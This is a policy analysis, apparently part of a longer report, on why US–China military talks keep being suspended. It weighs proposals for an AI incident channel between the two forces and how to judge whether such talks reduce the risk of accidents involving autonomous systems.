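In the hours after the collision, the two governments could use a hotline to stop their forces from treating one accident as the start of a campaign, arrange the return of the wreck, and correct the first message when engineers find the fault. The Americans could also say that they had withdrawn every boat running the same software.

If the boat were Chinese and the damaged ship American, the first message would probably arrive later, because the Chinese duty officer would need permission to send it. A text line that lets a junior officer acknowledge an alert would not remove that need. The two leaderships could avoid this delay by approving a standard message in advance, similar to the incident template that Qi Haotian has suggested. The duty officer would then only have to fill in the time, the position and what the other boats were doing.

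## Why the channels keep stalling

Even a message approved in advance needs a channel that both governments are willing to use. Since 2022 China has suspended talks or refused meetings with the US military several times, mostly over Taiwan. None of its stated reasons concerned AI. Contact has usually resumed around meetings between the two presidents, so the prospects for talks on military AI depend heavily on disputes that have little to do with AI.

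### Interruptions since 2022

The table includes refusals of a single meeting or visit as well as formal suspensions. The length given for each is the time until the next contact of the same kind.

| Start | What stopped | Reason given or reported | How long | What ended it | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | Commanders' talks, policy talks, maritime safety talks | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | 17 months for the policy talks, about 20 for the maritime talks, 25 for the commanders | Biden–Xi summit, November 2023 | None |
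| 29 May 2023 | Meeting between Lloyd Austin and Li Shangfu | US sanctions on Li | Almost 11 months, to the ministers' call of April 2024 | The same summit, and a new Chinese minister | None |
| 14 May 2024 | AI talks, after one round | None | 28 months | Trump and Xi's agreement to hold new talks, May 2026 | The talks were about AI; chips were probably an obstacle |
| 17 July 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | Arms sales to Taiwan | Over 28 months, with no new bilateral round on record | Not resumed | None stated |
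| September 2024 | Policy talks, after the 18th round | None | 15 months | Trump–Xi summit, October 2025 | None stated |
| November 2024 | Meeting between Austin and Dong Jun | Arms sales to Taiwan | 11 months, to the ministers' next meeting in person | The same summit | None |
| December 2025 | Planning for a visit by Elbridge Colby | Arms sales to Taiwan | At least 8 months; Colby had no invitation by August 2026 | Not known to have ended | None as a cause, but AI was a possible topic |

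The break of August 2022 is the best documented because China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of its measures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists the three defence channels and five kinds of civilian cooperation, including talks on climate change and work against drug trafficking. Contact was already limited before the break. According to the U.S. Air Force, the last policy talks had taken place in September 2021, and 28 months passed before the next round.

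In May 2023 China turned down a meeting between Defense Secretary Austin and Defence Minister Li in Singapore. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and Bloomberg reports that China had demanded the sanctions be lifted before any meeting. The Pentagon said the sanctions did not stop Austin from doing official business with Li, according to Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. Neither government gave way, and the sanctions stopped being an obstacle only when China dismissed Li that October.

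The arms control talks had stalled well before China announced a halt. The two governments held one round in November 2023. Inquirer's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*, an AFP report, notes that a White House official was already urging Beijing in January 2024 to respond to American ideas on reducing risk. When a journalist asked in July why China had not replied, the foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the "political atmosphere" and that China would hold off on a new round. According to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Lin also attacked American chip controls in answer to a different question, but he did not connect them to the arms control talks.

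Dong refused to meet Austin that November, within days of the Lima summit, where Biden had said that the two countries' military leaders were talking regularly. China again cited arms sales. Robertson quotes an American defence official who doubted that this was the real reason and listed earlier ones: sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

Both militaries had suspended contact before 2022. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a history for Congress, records that the United States cut off contacts in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown. The United States limited them again in 2001 after the EP-3 collision, with Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approving each exchange separately. China suspended exchanges in 2008 and 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan.

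### How little of this was about AI

Only the lapse of the Geneva talks involved AI directly. Among the other stalled talks, the closest connection to AI is in the arms sales that preceded the July 2024 halt. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists among them a $360 million package of loitering munitions and drones, which the United States approved that June. But Lin objected to arming Taiwan at all, so he would have objected to the packages for aircraft parts and electronics too.

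A dispute about something else can still hold up AI talks. When Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was trying to arrange a visit to Beijing in 2026, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund suggested he could use it to discuss crisis communications and military uses of AI. The visit stalled over missiles for Taiwan.

### Suspension as punishment

Chinese officials have described some suspensions as a penalty. Three days after the August 2022 announcement, Senior Colonel Wu Qian of the defence ministry called the measures a "necessary warning" over American and Taiwanese provocations, according to China Daily. American researchers think that China also uses suspensions to bargain. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) found that the Chinese military had used them to demand that the United States end arms sales, its legal limits on contacts and the Pentagon's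 annual report on Chinese military power.

This account fits the starting dates well, but it explains less well why some provocations led to a cancelled meeting and others did not. The United States approved arms sales to Taiwan in December 2023 and February 2024, just as the military channels were reopening. After two more sales in June 2024, China halted the nuclear talks but held the defence policy talks in September as usual. So a sale gives Beijing a reason to halt talks, but Chinese leaders still choose which talks to halt, if any.

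China may also have used the sales to explain a reluctance that had other causes. *China declines invitation to meet with U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin* (CBS News, 2023) cites a senior American official who told reporters in May 2023 that China had rejected or ignored over a dozen requests for meetings between leaders since 2021, and nearly ten for working-level contacts. These figures do not separate requests made before Pelosi's visit from later ones, but the official was describing a pattern that began before it.

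Suspending military talks has mostly failed to stop arms sales. China's suspension in 2008 did not prevent another large sale in January 2010. The pressure seems to have worked better in 2026, though China was then threatening something more valuable. The Trump administration planned to notify Congress in February of a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan but delayed after Chinese criticism, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. In September, China told Washington that it would cancel the leaders' meeting if Trump approved new sales first, according to sources cited by Kyodo in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Trump wanted that summit before the midterm elections. The package was still on hold afterwards, Wu (2026) reported in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan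 is stalled*.

Analysts disagreed about how much China hoped to gain. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected Beijing to use visits by Colby or Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to get the package delayed, divided or reduced. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, thought Chinese officials knew that sales would continue and mainly wanted to spare Xi embarrassment before his trip to Washington. Wilder's view fits the September threat, which applied only to sales approved before the leaders met.

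### One refusal, several explanations

Colby's failed attempt to visit Beijing shows how hard it is to establish why a particular contact did not happen. The Financial Times reported that China had cancelled early planning for the trip after the record $11.1 billion sale of December 2025 and then held up a second attempt while Trump considered the next package. Reuters had not been able to verify the report when Taipei Times (2026) published the Reuters version.

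In August Politico reported that Colby was still trying to visit China, and especially wanted to give a speech at a Chinese university. Global Times's summary of the article mentions two obstacles besides arms sales: no recent head of Pentagon policy had visited Beijing alone, and Hegseth appeared sceptical of the trip. An American source told Politico that Beijing had little reason to host an official who would lecture it. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, in *中国拒绝美鹰派副防长访华？* (2026), questioned whether the story was true, and argued that the two countries did not need the visit because their defence ministers had met and a hotline existed.

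The arms sale, protocol and Colby's long record of hawkish writing could each have been enough for China to object to receiving him. It was still willing to speak with him, since it sent a vice foreign minister to see him at the Pentagon in July.

### Trust before rules

Li Shangfu gave the clearest public version of the Chinese argument against relying on safety rules. He spoke in Singapore in June 2023, hours after a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the destroyer USS Chung-Hoon within 150 yards in the Taiwan Strait. He said that China already had codes for encounters at sea and in the air, that the incidents all happened near China, and that the best way to prevent them was for foreign forces to stay away. Breaking Defense's *'Mind your own business'* (2023) quotes an Australian analyst, Malcolm Davis, who took this to mean that China wants the US Navy out of East Asian waters. Richard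 Marles, Australia's defence minister, replied that disagreement over navigation rights makes it even more important for countries' forces to behave safely when they meet.

China also holds that political trust has to come before military dialogue. A Chinese spokeswoman said in May 2023 that the United States should "create the atmosphere and conditions" for talks. But Li said that channels at different levels "remained smooth", according to South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue*, though three had been closed for ten months.

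American patrols continued while the channels were closed and after they reopened, so the patrols cannot explain the timing of the interruptions. Li's objection may help explain why the commanders' call took longest to arrange. That line is useful mainly for managing encounters near China, and Li thought the Americans should avoid those encounters altogether. The maritime safety talks fit this explanation less well, because they deal with the same encounters but resumed five months earlier. However, they apply rules that China accepted in 2014, so resuming them required no new concession.

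### Secrecy, openness and American law

Both militaries fear exposure, and secrecy about AI adds to that fear. But it is also a weak explanation of the timing, because neither side's secrets changed much between November 2023, when the channels were shut, and January 2024, when the policy talks met.

A 1999 law governs what American officers may show the Chinese military and requires reports to Congress on contacts (Congressional Research Service, 2005). It cannot explain why the channels stall or recover, because it has been in force through every suspension and recovery since. China regularly lists the law among the obstacles to better relations.

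These explanations better explain why some channels take so much longer than others to resume. Ministers can resume calls by repeating known positions. Nuclear talks, which have been suspended for more than two years, would require China to discuss forces that it prefers to keep obscure. They have also stalled without a dispute over arms sales. In June 2007 the Pentagon official Richard Lawless told Congress that the Chinese military had not responded to an agreement at the previous year's presidential summit to discuss nuclear arms. Talks on military AI would probably be more like the nuclear talks than the ministers' calls, because officers would have to reveal something for the talks to be useful.

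Congress has contributed more to the interruptions through its actions on Taiwan than through its rules on exchanges. Beijing closed three channels over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as speaker of the House. In April 2024 Congress approved $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan, and in 2026 members of both parties urged Trump to go ahead with the delayed weapons sales. American law also requires the government to help Taiwan defend itself, so no president can promise Beijing that the sales will stop.

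### Purges and changes of government

Purges in the Chinese command have not clearly closed channels since 2022, although instability there is an obvious possible cause of the stalls. Dong was China's third defence minister in three years when he refused to meet Austin, and an officer who might soon face investigation has good reason to avoid foreigners. But Li's dismissal removed a dispute over sanctions, and there were more working-level meetings in 2026 than in 2025, even though Zhang Youxia was put under investigation that January. The purges may have done more damage at the top, by removing the senior generals whom an American defence secretary would most want to meet.

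Changes of American administration fit the long gap in the policy talks better. Biden had two months left in office when Dong declined the meeting, and the new administration took most of its first year to hold a round. Similarly, after George W. Bush took office in 2001, Rumsfeld reviewed all military contacts with China, the EP-3 collision interrupted the review, and regular defence talks did not resume until late 2002. Both transitions coincided with another shock, the collision in 2001 and the tariff increases in 2025, so it is hard to say how much of each delay the transition caused.

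Changes in personnel can put the channels at risk even within a single administration. *Claims Hegseth 'on verge of losing job' raise questions* (The Star, August 2026) reported that Trump was losing patience with Hegseth over the war with Iran, and that this raised doubts about the future of defence ties with China.

### Why talks return around summits

Talks have tended to resume around summits and state visits, which makes the recoveries easier to explain than the breaks. The policy talks of January 2024 and December 2025 each ended a long gap within two months of a summit. The pattern goes back at least to late 2002, when defence talks followed President Jiang Zemin's visit to Bush's ranch in Texas. The Congressional Research Service records that after the 2010 suspension, talks resumed that December and China invited Defense Secretary Robert Gates to visit in January 2011, the month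 of President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington.

A summit is probably not the sole cause, since some of these contacts came before the leaders met. More likely, both governments first decide to improve relations, and officials then use military talks to prepare for the summit and to show results after it. Chinese officers can attend safely once Xi has approved better relations.

A summit does not guarantee cooperation, though. Dong refused to meet Austin days after the Lima summit. In November 2007 China agreed in principle to the defence hotline during a visit by Gates, but later that month it refused to let American warships into Hong Kong, including minesweepers in distress. Lima differed from the summits that worked because Biden was leaving office and could neither offer Beijing much nor make it regret a refusal.

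### The thaw of 2026

If disputes over technology closed military channels, those between the United States and China should have suffered in November 2026. Days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, Washington expanded its restrictions on Chinese access to technology for AI. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs on AI chips first among the tests facing the two countries.

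The military meetings still went ahead. The crisis communication group met at the start of the month, and going by Xinhua's dates, the maritime talks opened in Shanghai on the day Trump landed. The Chinese account of the summit also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

One explanation, which the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero gave to China Money Network, is that Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions inside the American administration, so Xi had a reason to protect the relationship with Trump. On this view, cancelling military talks would have damaged the one connection that might get the controls relaxed. China also had a more suitable way to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire that month, and letting the ban resume would hurt American industry directly.

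The timing counts against another explanation, that American toughness brought about the improvement. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst in New Zealand, told Robson that "power respects power", and that Washington could offer military cooperation because it had shown in the trade dispute that it would accept economic costs. But Washington was at its toughest on tariffs in the first half of 2025, when no policy talks took place, and the improvement came after the two governments had begun to settle.

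The most important fact about the 2026 thaw may be that Trump had not approved the $14 billion package, so the most common reason for a suspension was missing. The thaw is therefore good evidence that chip controls alone do not close the military channels, but it does little to show that the channels have become harder to disrupt.

The December 2025 sale, the largest ever, partly tested how sturdy the channels are. Beijing reacted angrily, but Hegseth still travelled there with Trump five months later, the first American defence secretary to visit since 2018, and the maritime officers met in Hawaii the same month. Colby's trip was the only military contact known to have been disrupted. China may have held back because it expected to influence the next package. If so, approving that package would bring a stronger response.

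Chips could still disrupt the civilian AI dialogue, which meets under the trade mechanism. The trade truce needs extending by 10 January.

### Keeping a technical channel out of politics

Several proposals would protect useful talks by separating them from the wider relationship. The American argument is that a dispute over Taiwan makes an accident more dangerous, so it is the worst time to stop discussing accidents. When China halted the nuclear talks in 2024, the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said that tying them to arms sales "undermines strategic stability". Lin's statement for China offered communication on arms control only if the United States respected its "core interests". Separating the talks would require Beijing to give up a means of protest, and Washington has not said what it would offer in exchange.

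Elmgren and Koh propose putting civilians in charge of an AI incident line because China tends to suspend military contacts. The August 2022 list weakens this argument, because five of its eight measures stopped civilian cooperation. The list also included the maritime safety talks, so their technical content did not protect them. The best evidence that technical content can help comes from the United States and Russia, which have kept exchanging missile launch notices since 2022, although their stability talks and the NATO–Russia Council stopped. The notices require no meetings or expressions of goodwill, and they give each side information it wants. An AI channel that carried short, routine messages might last for the same reasons, but one that depended on delegations visiting each other's capitals probably would not.

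### Fixed calendars

When a meeting already has a date, officials don't have to decide again to hold it, and those who want to skip it have to say so. The best example is the maritime talks, which already have an agreed agenda for 2027. A Chinese military expert told Global Times that regular talks of this kind help reduce miscalculation.

The policy talks were annual until 2022, but their regular schedule did not prevent their suspension. A published calendar may even make suspension easier, because it gives a government a visible event to cancel in protest. Officials also use the policy talks to plan the year's other exchanges, so missing one round can delay several meetings. Groups that set their own next date, as the maritime officers do, avoid that problem as long as both governments let them meet.

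Before Xi's September visit, analysts quoted in CNA's *Trump, Xi meet in Washington* (2026) asked whether the summit could help build a relationship that depends less on Trump and Xi themselves. The maritime calendar for 2027 is a small step in that direction, and it will mean more if the officers still meet after a large arms sale.

### Less publicity

When talks are quiet, a government has less to gain from publicly refusing them and avoids criticism at home for attending. Events in 2026 offer some support for this. Colby's visit, which would have been prominent and might have included a speech, stalled, while the November crisis communication meeting went ahead with little attention. But the two also differed in rank and purpose, and China had approved the working group as part of what the presidents agreed, so low publicity may have had little to do with why the meeting went ahead.

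Quiet talks are also easier to abandon. The Geneva talks on AI lapsed without either government having to announce or defend the decision, and the nuclear talks had been stalled for months before China acknowledged it in response to a journalist's question. American law also limits secrecy by requiring the Pentagon to report on its contacts with the Chinese military. If the two governments kept the agenda private but made the meeting date public, officers could speak freely about how drones behave, and people would still notice a missed meeting.

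### Giving China less to react to

Washington could also try to avoid the triggers, or care less about the response. Delaying arms sales seems to have helped in 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations says the delay makes it harder for Taiwan to buy the weapons it needs and weakens the case for it to spend more on defence. If delaying sales keeps the talks going, Beijing would also learn that threatening to stop them works.

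American sceptics of military contact take the opposite approach. They argue, in Kan's summary, that American officials give China leverage by showing how much they value the talks. An administration that accepted cancelled meetings calmly would reduce that leverage. Staying calm would be harder with a channel meant for AI accidents, because the United States would most need an answer when China was most likely to refuse.

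## How anyone could tell whether the talks reduce risk

American officials could judge how much a cancelled meeting matters if they knew whether the meetings prevent accidents. The best available figures are the Pentagon's counts of risky intercepts, in which Chinese fighters fly dangerously close to other countries' military aircraft. The counts fell sharply in late 2023, but the decline began before the military talks reopened. Neither government has published a comparable count for encounters with autonomous systems.

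### The count of risky intercepts

Most intercepts are routine. General Wilsbach, a US Air Force commander, said in September 2023 that it was "not uncommon" for Chinese aircraft to intercept American ones ten times a day, and that they usually did so safely (The Washington Times, 2023).

The following month Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon official responsible for the region, announced that Chinese pilots had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. Cases involving allied and partner aircraft brought the total to nearly 300. Garamone's *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft* lists reckless manoeuvres, flares, and approaches that were too fast or too close. One fighter crossed 100 yards in front of an American aircraft.

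| Period | Military talks | Risky intercepts of US aircraft | Allied and partner aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade before autumn 2021 | Mostly open | Fewer than in the next two years | No total given |
| Autumn 2021 to autumn 2023 | Open until August 2022, then largely suspended | More than 180 | Roughly 100 |
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | Reopening in stages | Fewer, but no number given | Unsafe manoeuvres continued |

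The last row comes from the Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). Ratner called the fall "substantial" but gave no figure either. The next year's edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists the year's military contacts but gives no count of intercepts alongside them. It predicts that the two forces will increasingly operate close together. In *China’s air and maritime coercion*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute relies on the Pentagon's finding and promises to record any return of unsafe intercepts of US aircraft.

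### Why the fall does not show that talks work

The dates fit badly with the idea that military talks reduced risky intercepts. These intercepts increased from autumn 2021, when the channels were still open. The two sides held policy talks that September and maritime safety talks in December, the last before April 2024 according to The Washington Times (2024). The decline began while the channels were closed. CNN's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* dates the last unsafe intercept to 24 October 2023, when a fighter came within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber. This was three weeks before Biden and Xi met, and eight weeks before their most senior officers spoke. CBS News reported in December 2024 that more talks had "coincided with" fewer risky intercepts, which is true of the year as a whole but leaves out the order of events.

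The drop was probably too large to be chance. The earlier average of seven or eight cases a month would have meant about fifteen over the next two months, and officials told CNN there had been no major ones. But the officials may have been using a stricter standard than the earlier count did. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had said that not all of the 180 cases were "unsafe and unprofessional", although all were worrying (The Washington Times (2023)).

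Orders from China's leaders are the most likely explanation. Ratner had called the intercepts a "centralized and concerted campaign", and leaders directing such a campaign could also stop it. The Pentagon found that unsafe manoeuvres near the forces of America's allies continued. In October 2026 the Philippines said that a Chinese fighter had repeatedly flown close to one of its patrol aircraft, while China accused the aircraft of entering its airspace illegally, according to CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026). If Chinese pilots had simply become more careful, allied crews should have benefited too, so China seems to have changed its policy towards Washington in particular.

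Ratner credited the Pentagon's publicity and "very senior level diplomacy". The publicity did not work at once, because the B-52 intercept came a week after the Pentagon released its footage. The diplomacy is a more plausible explanation, but it consisted of preparations for a summit rather than working-group talks between colonels.

The best public estimates show no drop in American patrols that would explain the drop in risky intercepts. They come from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a think tank at Peking University. Newsweek (2024) gives SCSPI's estimates as about 1,000 reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2020, 1,200 in 2021, and about 1,000 in each of the next two years. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2025) puts 2024 at about 1,000 again.

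But SCSPI also found that the United States had reduced "provocative" flights close to China in 2024. American warships passed through the Taiwan Strait five times that year, down from fifteen in 2020. If American crews were keeping further away, Chinese pilots had less reason to challenge them. SCSPI, as a Chinese institute, has some interest in attributing the calm to American restraint, but this explanation deserves as much attention as the talks.

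Flights rose again to about 1,200 in 2025, mostly because of drones and wider access to Philippine bases, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026). SCSPI's director, Hu Bo, complained of closer and more dangerous American approaches. A Pentagon count of risky intercepts for 2025 would be especially useful, because if they stayed low while flights increased, fewer patrols could not explain the improvement.

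Changes in reporting are harder to rule out. The Pentagon publicised the 2023 cases to put pressure on Beijing, and a government that wants better relations has less reason to publicise such cases. In the preface to its 2025 report, the Pentagon described relations as stronger than they had been in many years. There is no evidence that it reclassified close passes as safe, but only a fixed definition and a yearly figure could show that it had not.

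The figure should also be a rate, to show whether intercepts had become safer or only less frequent. If Chinese aircraft intercepted ten American aircraft every day for two years, the total would be about 7,300, and the 180 risky cases would be about 2.5 per cent of it. Ten a day was probably above average, so the true share may have been higher.

Even a lower rate would reflect only one kind of danger. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider increase in Chinese military activity that continued after pilots became more careful around American aircraft.

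### Comparing rivals that have hotlines

Comparing many pairs of rivals is also unreliable, because governments tend to set up hotlines where they already fear war. India and Pakistan have one and keep fighting, while many countries that have never threatened each other have none. A simple comparison would therefore make hotlines look dangerous even if they reduced the risk of war. This may help explain why *Call Me Maybe* found so little evidence on how well hotlines work.

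A better comparison would be within one relationship. The head of US Indo-Pacific Command held a call with China's Southern Theater Command in September 2024, but there is no public record of a similar call with the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. If such calls make encounters safer, risky intercepts should have fallen faster over the South China Sea than near Taiwan. The totals Ratner announced do not separate the two areas. Even if they did, the calls might not explain a difference, because Beijing might treat Taiwan differently for other reasons.

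### What experiments have tested

Experiments avoid this difficulty because researchers choose at random who receives a message. To test whether an explanation calms people after an accident, a researcher could tell all participants that a rival's autonomous boat had rammed their country's warship. One group would hear nothing more, another would learn that the rival had promptly reported a malfunction, and a third would learn that the rival had also apologized. The researcher would then compare the share of each group that wanted to retaliate.

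If an apology cut support for retaliation from 50 to 40 per cent, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Few researchers can recruit that many serving officers, so most use members of the public. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on an accident with an autonomous weapon, though existing studies test related questions.

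The most relevant study is *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), which compares crises involving drones with crises involving crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot, an effect he calls "remote-controlled restraint". A leader who has lost only a machine may have more time to wait for an explanation. But the drones in his study were remotely piloted, so a person was responsible for what they did. Losing a drone is also different from having one hit your ship and injure your sailors. Players in a war game also know that nobody will die and that their careers do not depend on what they decide.

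CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey experiment in which experts and the general public answered questions about deploying and shooting down drones. Comparing their answers helps check whether public samples can stand in for people with professional knowledge, though an expert filling in a survey still has much more time to decide than a captain in a real incident.

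*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public. The researchers varied how work was divided between people and machines, then measured support for using force, trust in the systems, and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. The findings are relevant to whether a government will admit a fault through an incident channel, because an admission abroad may bring blame at home. They don't cover how the other country would react, which such a channel depends on.

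A rival may also hold back without believing the explanation it receives. *Denying the Obvious* uses three experiments, the first with 954 participants, to investigate why actions that a state only nominally conceals do not lead to escalation. An army that reports a "malfunction" might similarly give even a doubtful rival an excuse for restraint. That inference from covert action to accidents would need its own test.

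*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) comes closest to testing people who hold power. Its experiments used members of the British parliament as well as public samples, including 800 British citizens recruited online in September 2023. In a hypothetical crisis with Russia, participants found a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out than if people would. The study defends using public samples by citing experiments in which Israeli members of parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. That argument is weaker for China, where the Central Military Commission makes such decisions and voters cannot remove its members. A British politician's answer also does not show what a Chinese naval officer would do with a message from an American ship.

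### War games in which players can talk

A war game could test an AI incident channel more realistically. Two teams would command forces that include autonomous boats, and one boat would malfunction. In half of the games the teams could exchange text messages immediately, and in the other half they would have to wait 48 hours, as the defence telephone link requires. The organisers would record which team fired first, how long it took to fire, and whether the teams recognised the malfunction as an accident.

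No published game appears to compare teams that can communicate with teams that cannot. Jacquelyn Schneider's scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue included malfunctions, but the published accounts do not describe such a comparison.

Gathering enough evidence from such games would also take many officers. Twenty officers in two teams influence each other, so they produce only one outcome, and fifty games might require a thousand officers. Software could play the game thousands of times, but the results would show how the software behaves, not how officers do. Even with real officers, the most important obstacle would be hard to reproduce. A real Chinese duty officer may have to wait for permission from Beijing before answering a message, but a player can answer as soon as it arrives.

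### What would count as success

The most persuasive evidence would show that talks about a particular danger changed what armed forces do. There is no public example of this for AI.

| Evidence | Closest public example | Public example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One side reports an incident, the other investigates, and both close the case | At the April 2024 maritime talks, both sides reviewed specific safety incidents | None |
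| A force changes its doctrine or procedures after an exchange | The US Navy changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers | None |
| Officials use the channel in a crisis and it affects a decision | Milley's call in autumn 2020 was meant to reassure his Chinese counterpart, though its effect on Chinese decisions is not public | None; neither government had announced by early December 2026 that the AI incident channel was open |

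The U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* shows that officers discussed actual events, but not whether either side accepted a complaint or changed anything. Michael Chase of the Pentagon described the talks in CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) as a chance for each side to raise the other's unsafe behaviour. To consider a complaint resolved, an outsider would want to know that the accused side had replied, what it had changed, and whether the problem had come back.

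The two governments could publish some of this without exposing their systems. For example, they might report each year that they had raised twelve incidents, answered nine and closed five, and that two involved uncrewed craft. A low total could mean either that the machines were safe or that officers didn't bother to report incidents, so the share of incidents answered would be more informative.

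Armies revise their doctrine for many reasons, so a change can be credited to talks only if documents connect the two. If the next version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons resembled a Chinese proposal, the resemblance alone would not show that talks had led to it. A dated exchange followed by a specific amendment would be better evidence. The American and Chinese militaries held the first meeting of a Terms and Translations Working Group in June 2024, so if they published the group's work, a definition of autonomy that both later adopted could be traced to it.

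To show that a call reduced risk in a crisis, officials would need evidence that it went through, what they believed beforehand and what they did differently afterwards. Such records usually stay secret for decades, and participants have reason to exaggerate their own part. A more immediate test would be whether an AI channel kept working after a large arms sale to Taiwan, when Beijing had a political reason to close it.

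### Could the talks do harm?

Critics usually complain that military talks waste time, but some think the talks can make matters worse. Beijing uses suspensions as punishment and also values working-level talks partly for "shaping U.S. behavior", according to the Pentagon's 2025 report. If Washington quietly cancelled patrols to keep a meeting on the calendar, there would be fewer incidents and the meeting would seem to have reduced risk, even though the drop came from a US concession.

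Talks can also give false assurance. Suppose Chinese officers tell an American captain that their uncrewed boats stop when they lose contact with their operators. A software update later changes this behaviour, but the captain still relies on the briefing and lets a boat come closer than he otherwise would. The briefing has then made a collision more likely, even if the officers were honest.

Officials can also use a meeting to repeat complaints or make threats. The British experiments suggest that a government could use a meeting on AI to make its threats more believable, by telling its rival that part of its nuclear retaliation was automatic. This might deter an attack, but automatic retaliation would also leave less chance to correct a false alarm.

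In reply, Ratner conceded at the CSIS event that there was "good reason to be skeptical" that military contacts would change Chinese perceptions, strategy or behaviour. He valued them because they let Washington explain what it was about to do, or warn China against a particular step. Chase gave the example of a cyberattack. If Chinese officials have misjudged how the United States would respond, telling them beforehand may stop them from going ahead. On this view, messaging is one of the main purposes of talks, and it can reduce risk even if the two sides never agree.

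This defence is hard to test because nobody can easily count the attacks that a warning prevented. Warnings also work only if the other side listens. Ratner said that China had explicitly refused to discuss its military modernisation, including its nuclear forces, and that the two sides were not having the conversations they needed about space and cyber.

The danger of false assurance is easier to manage with machines that the other side can watch, such as uncrewed boats, than with software that sorts missile warnings, which rivals cannot observe. Officers could treat what they hear in talks as predictions and check them at sea. If the Chinese navy says its boats stop when they lose contact, American crews can record whether boats that appear to have lost contact do stop. A few years of accurate predictions would justify some trust, and after a wrong one captains would know to keep their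 distance.
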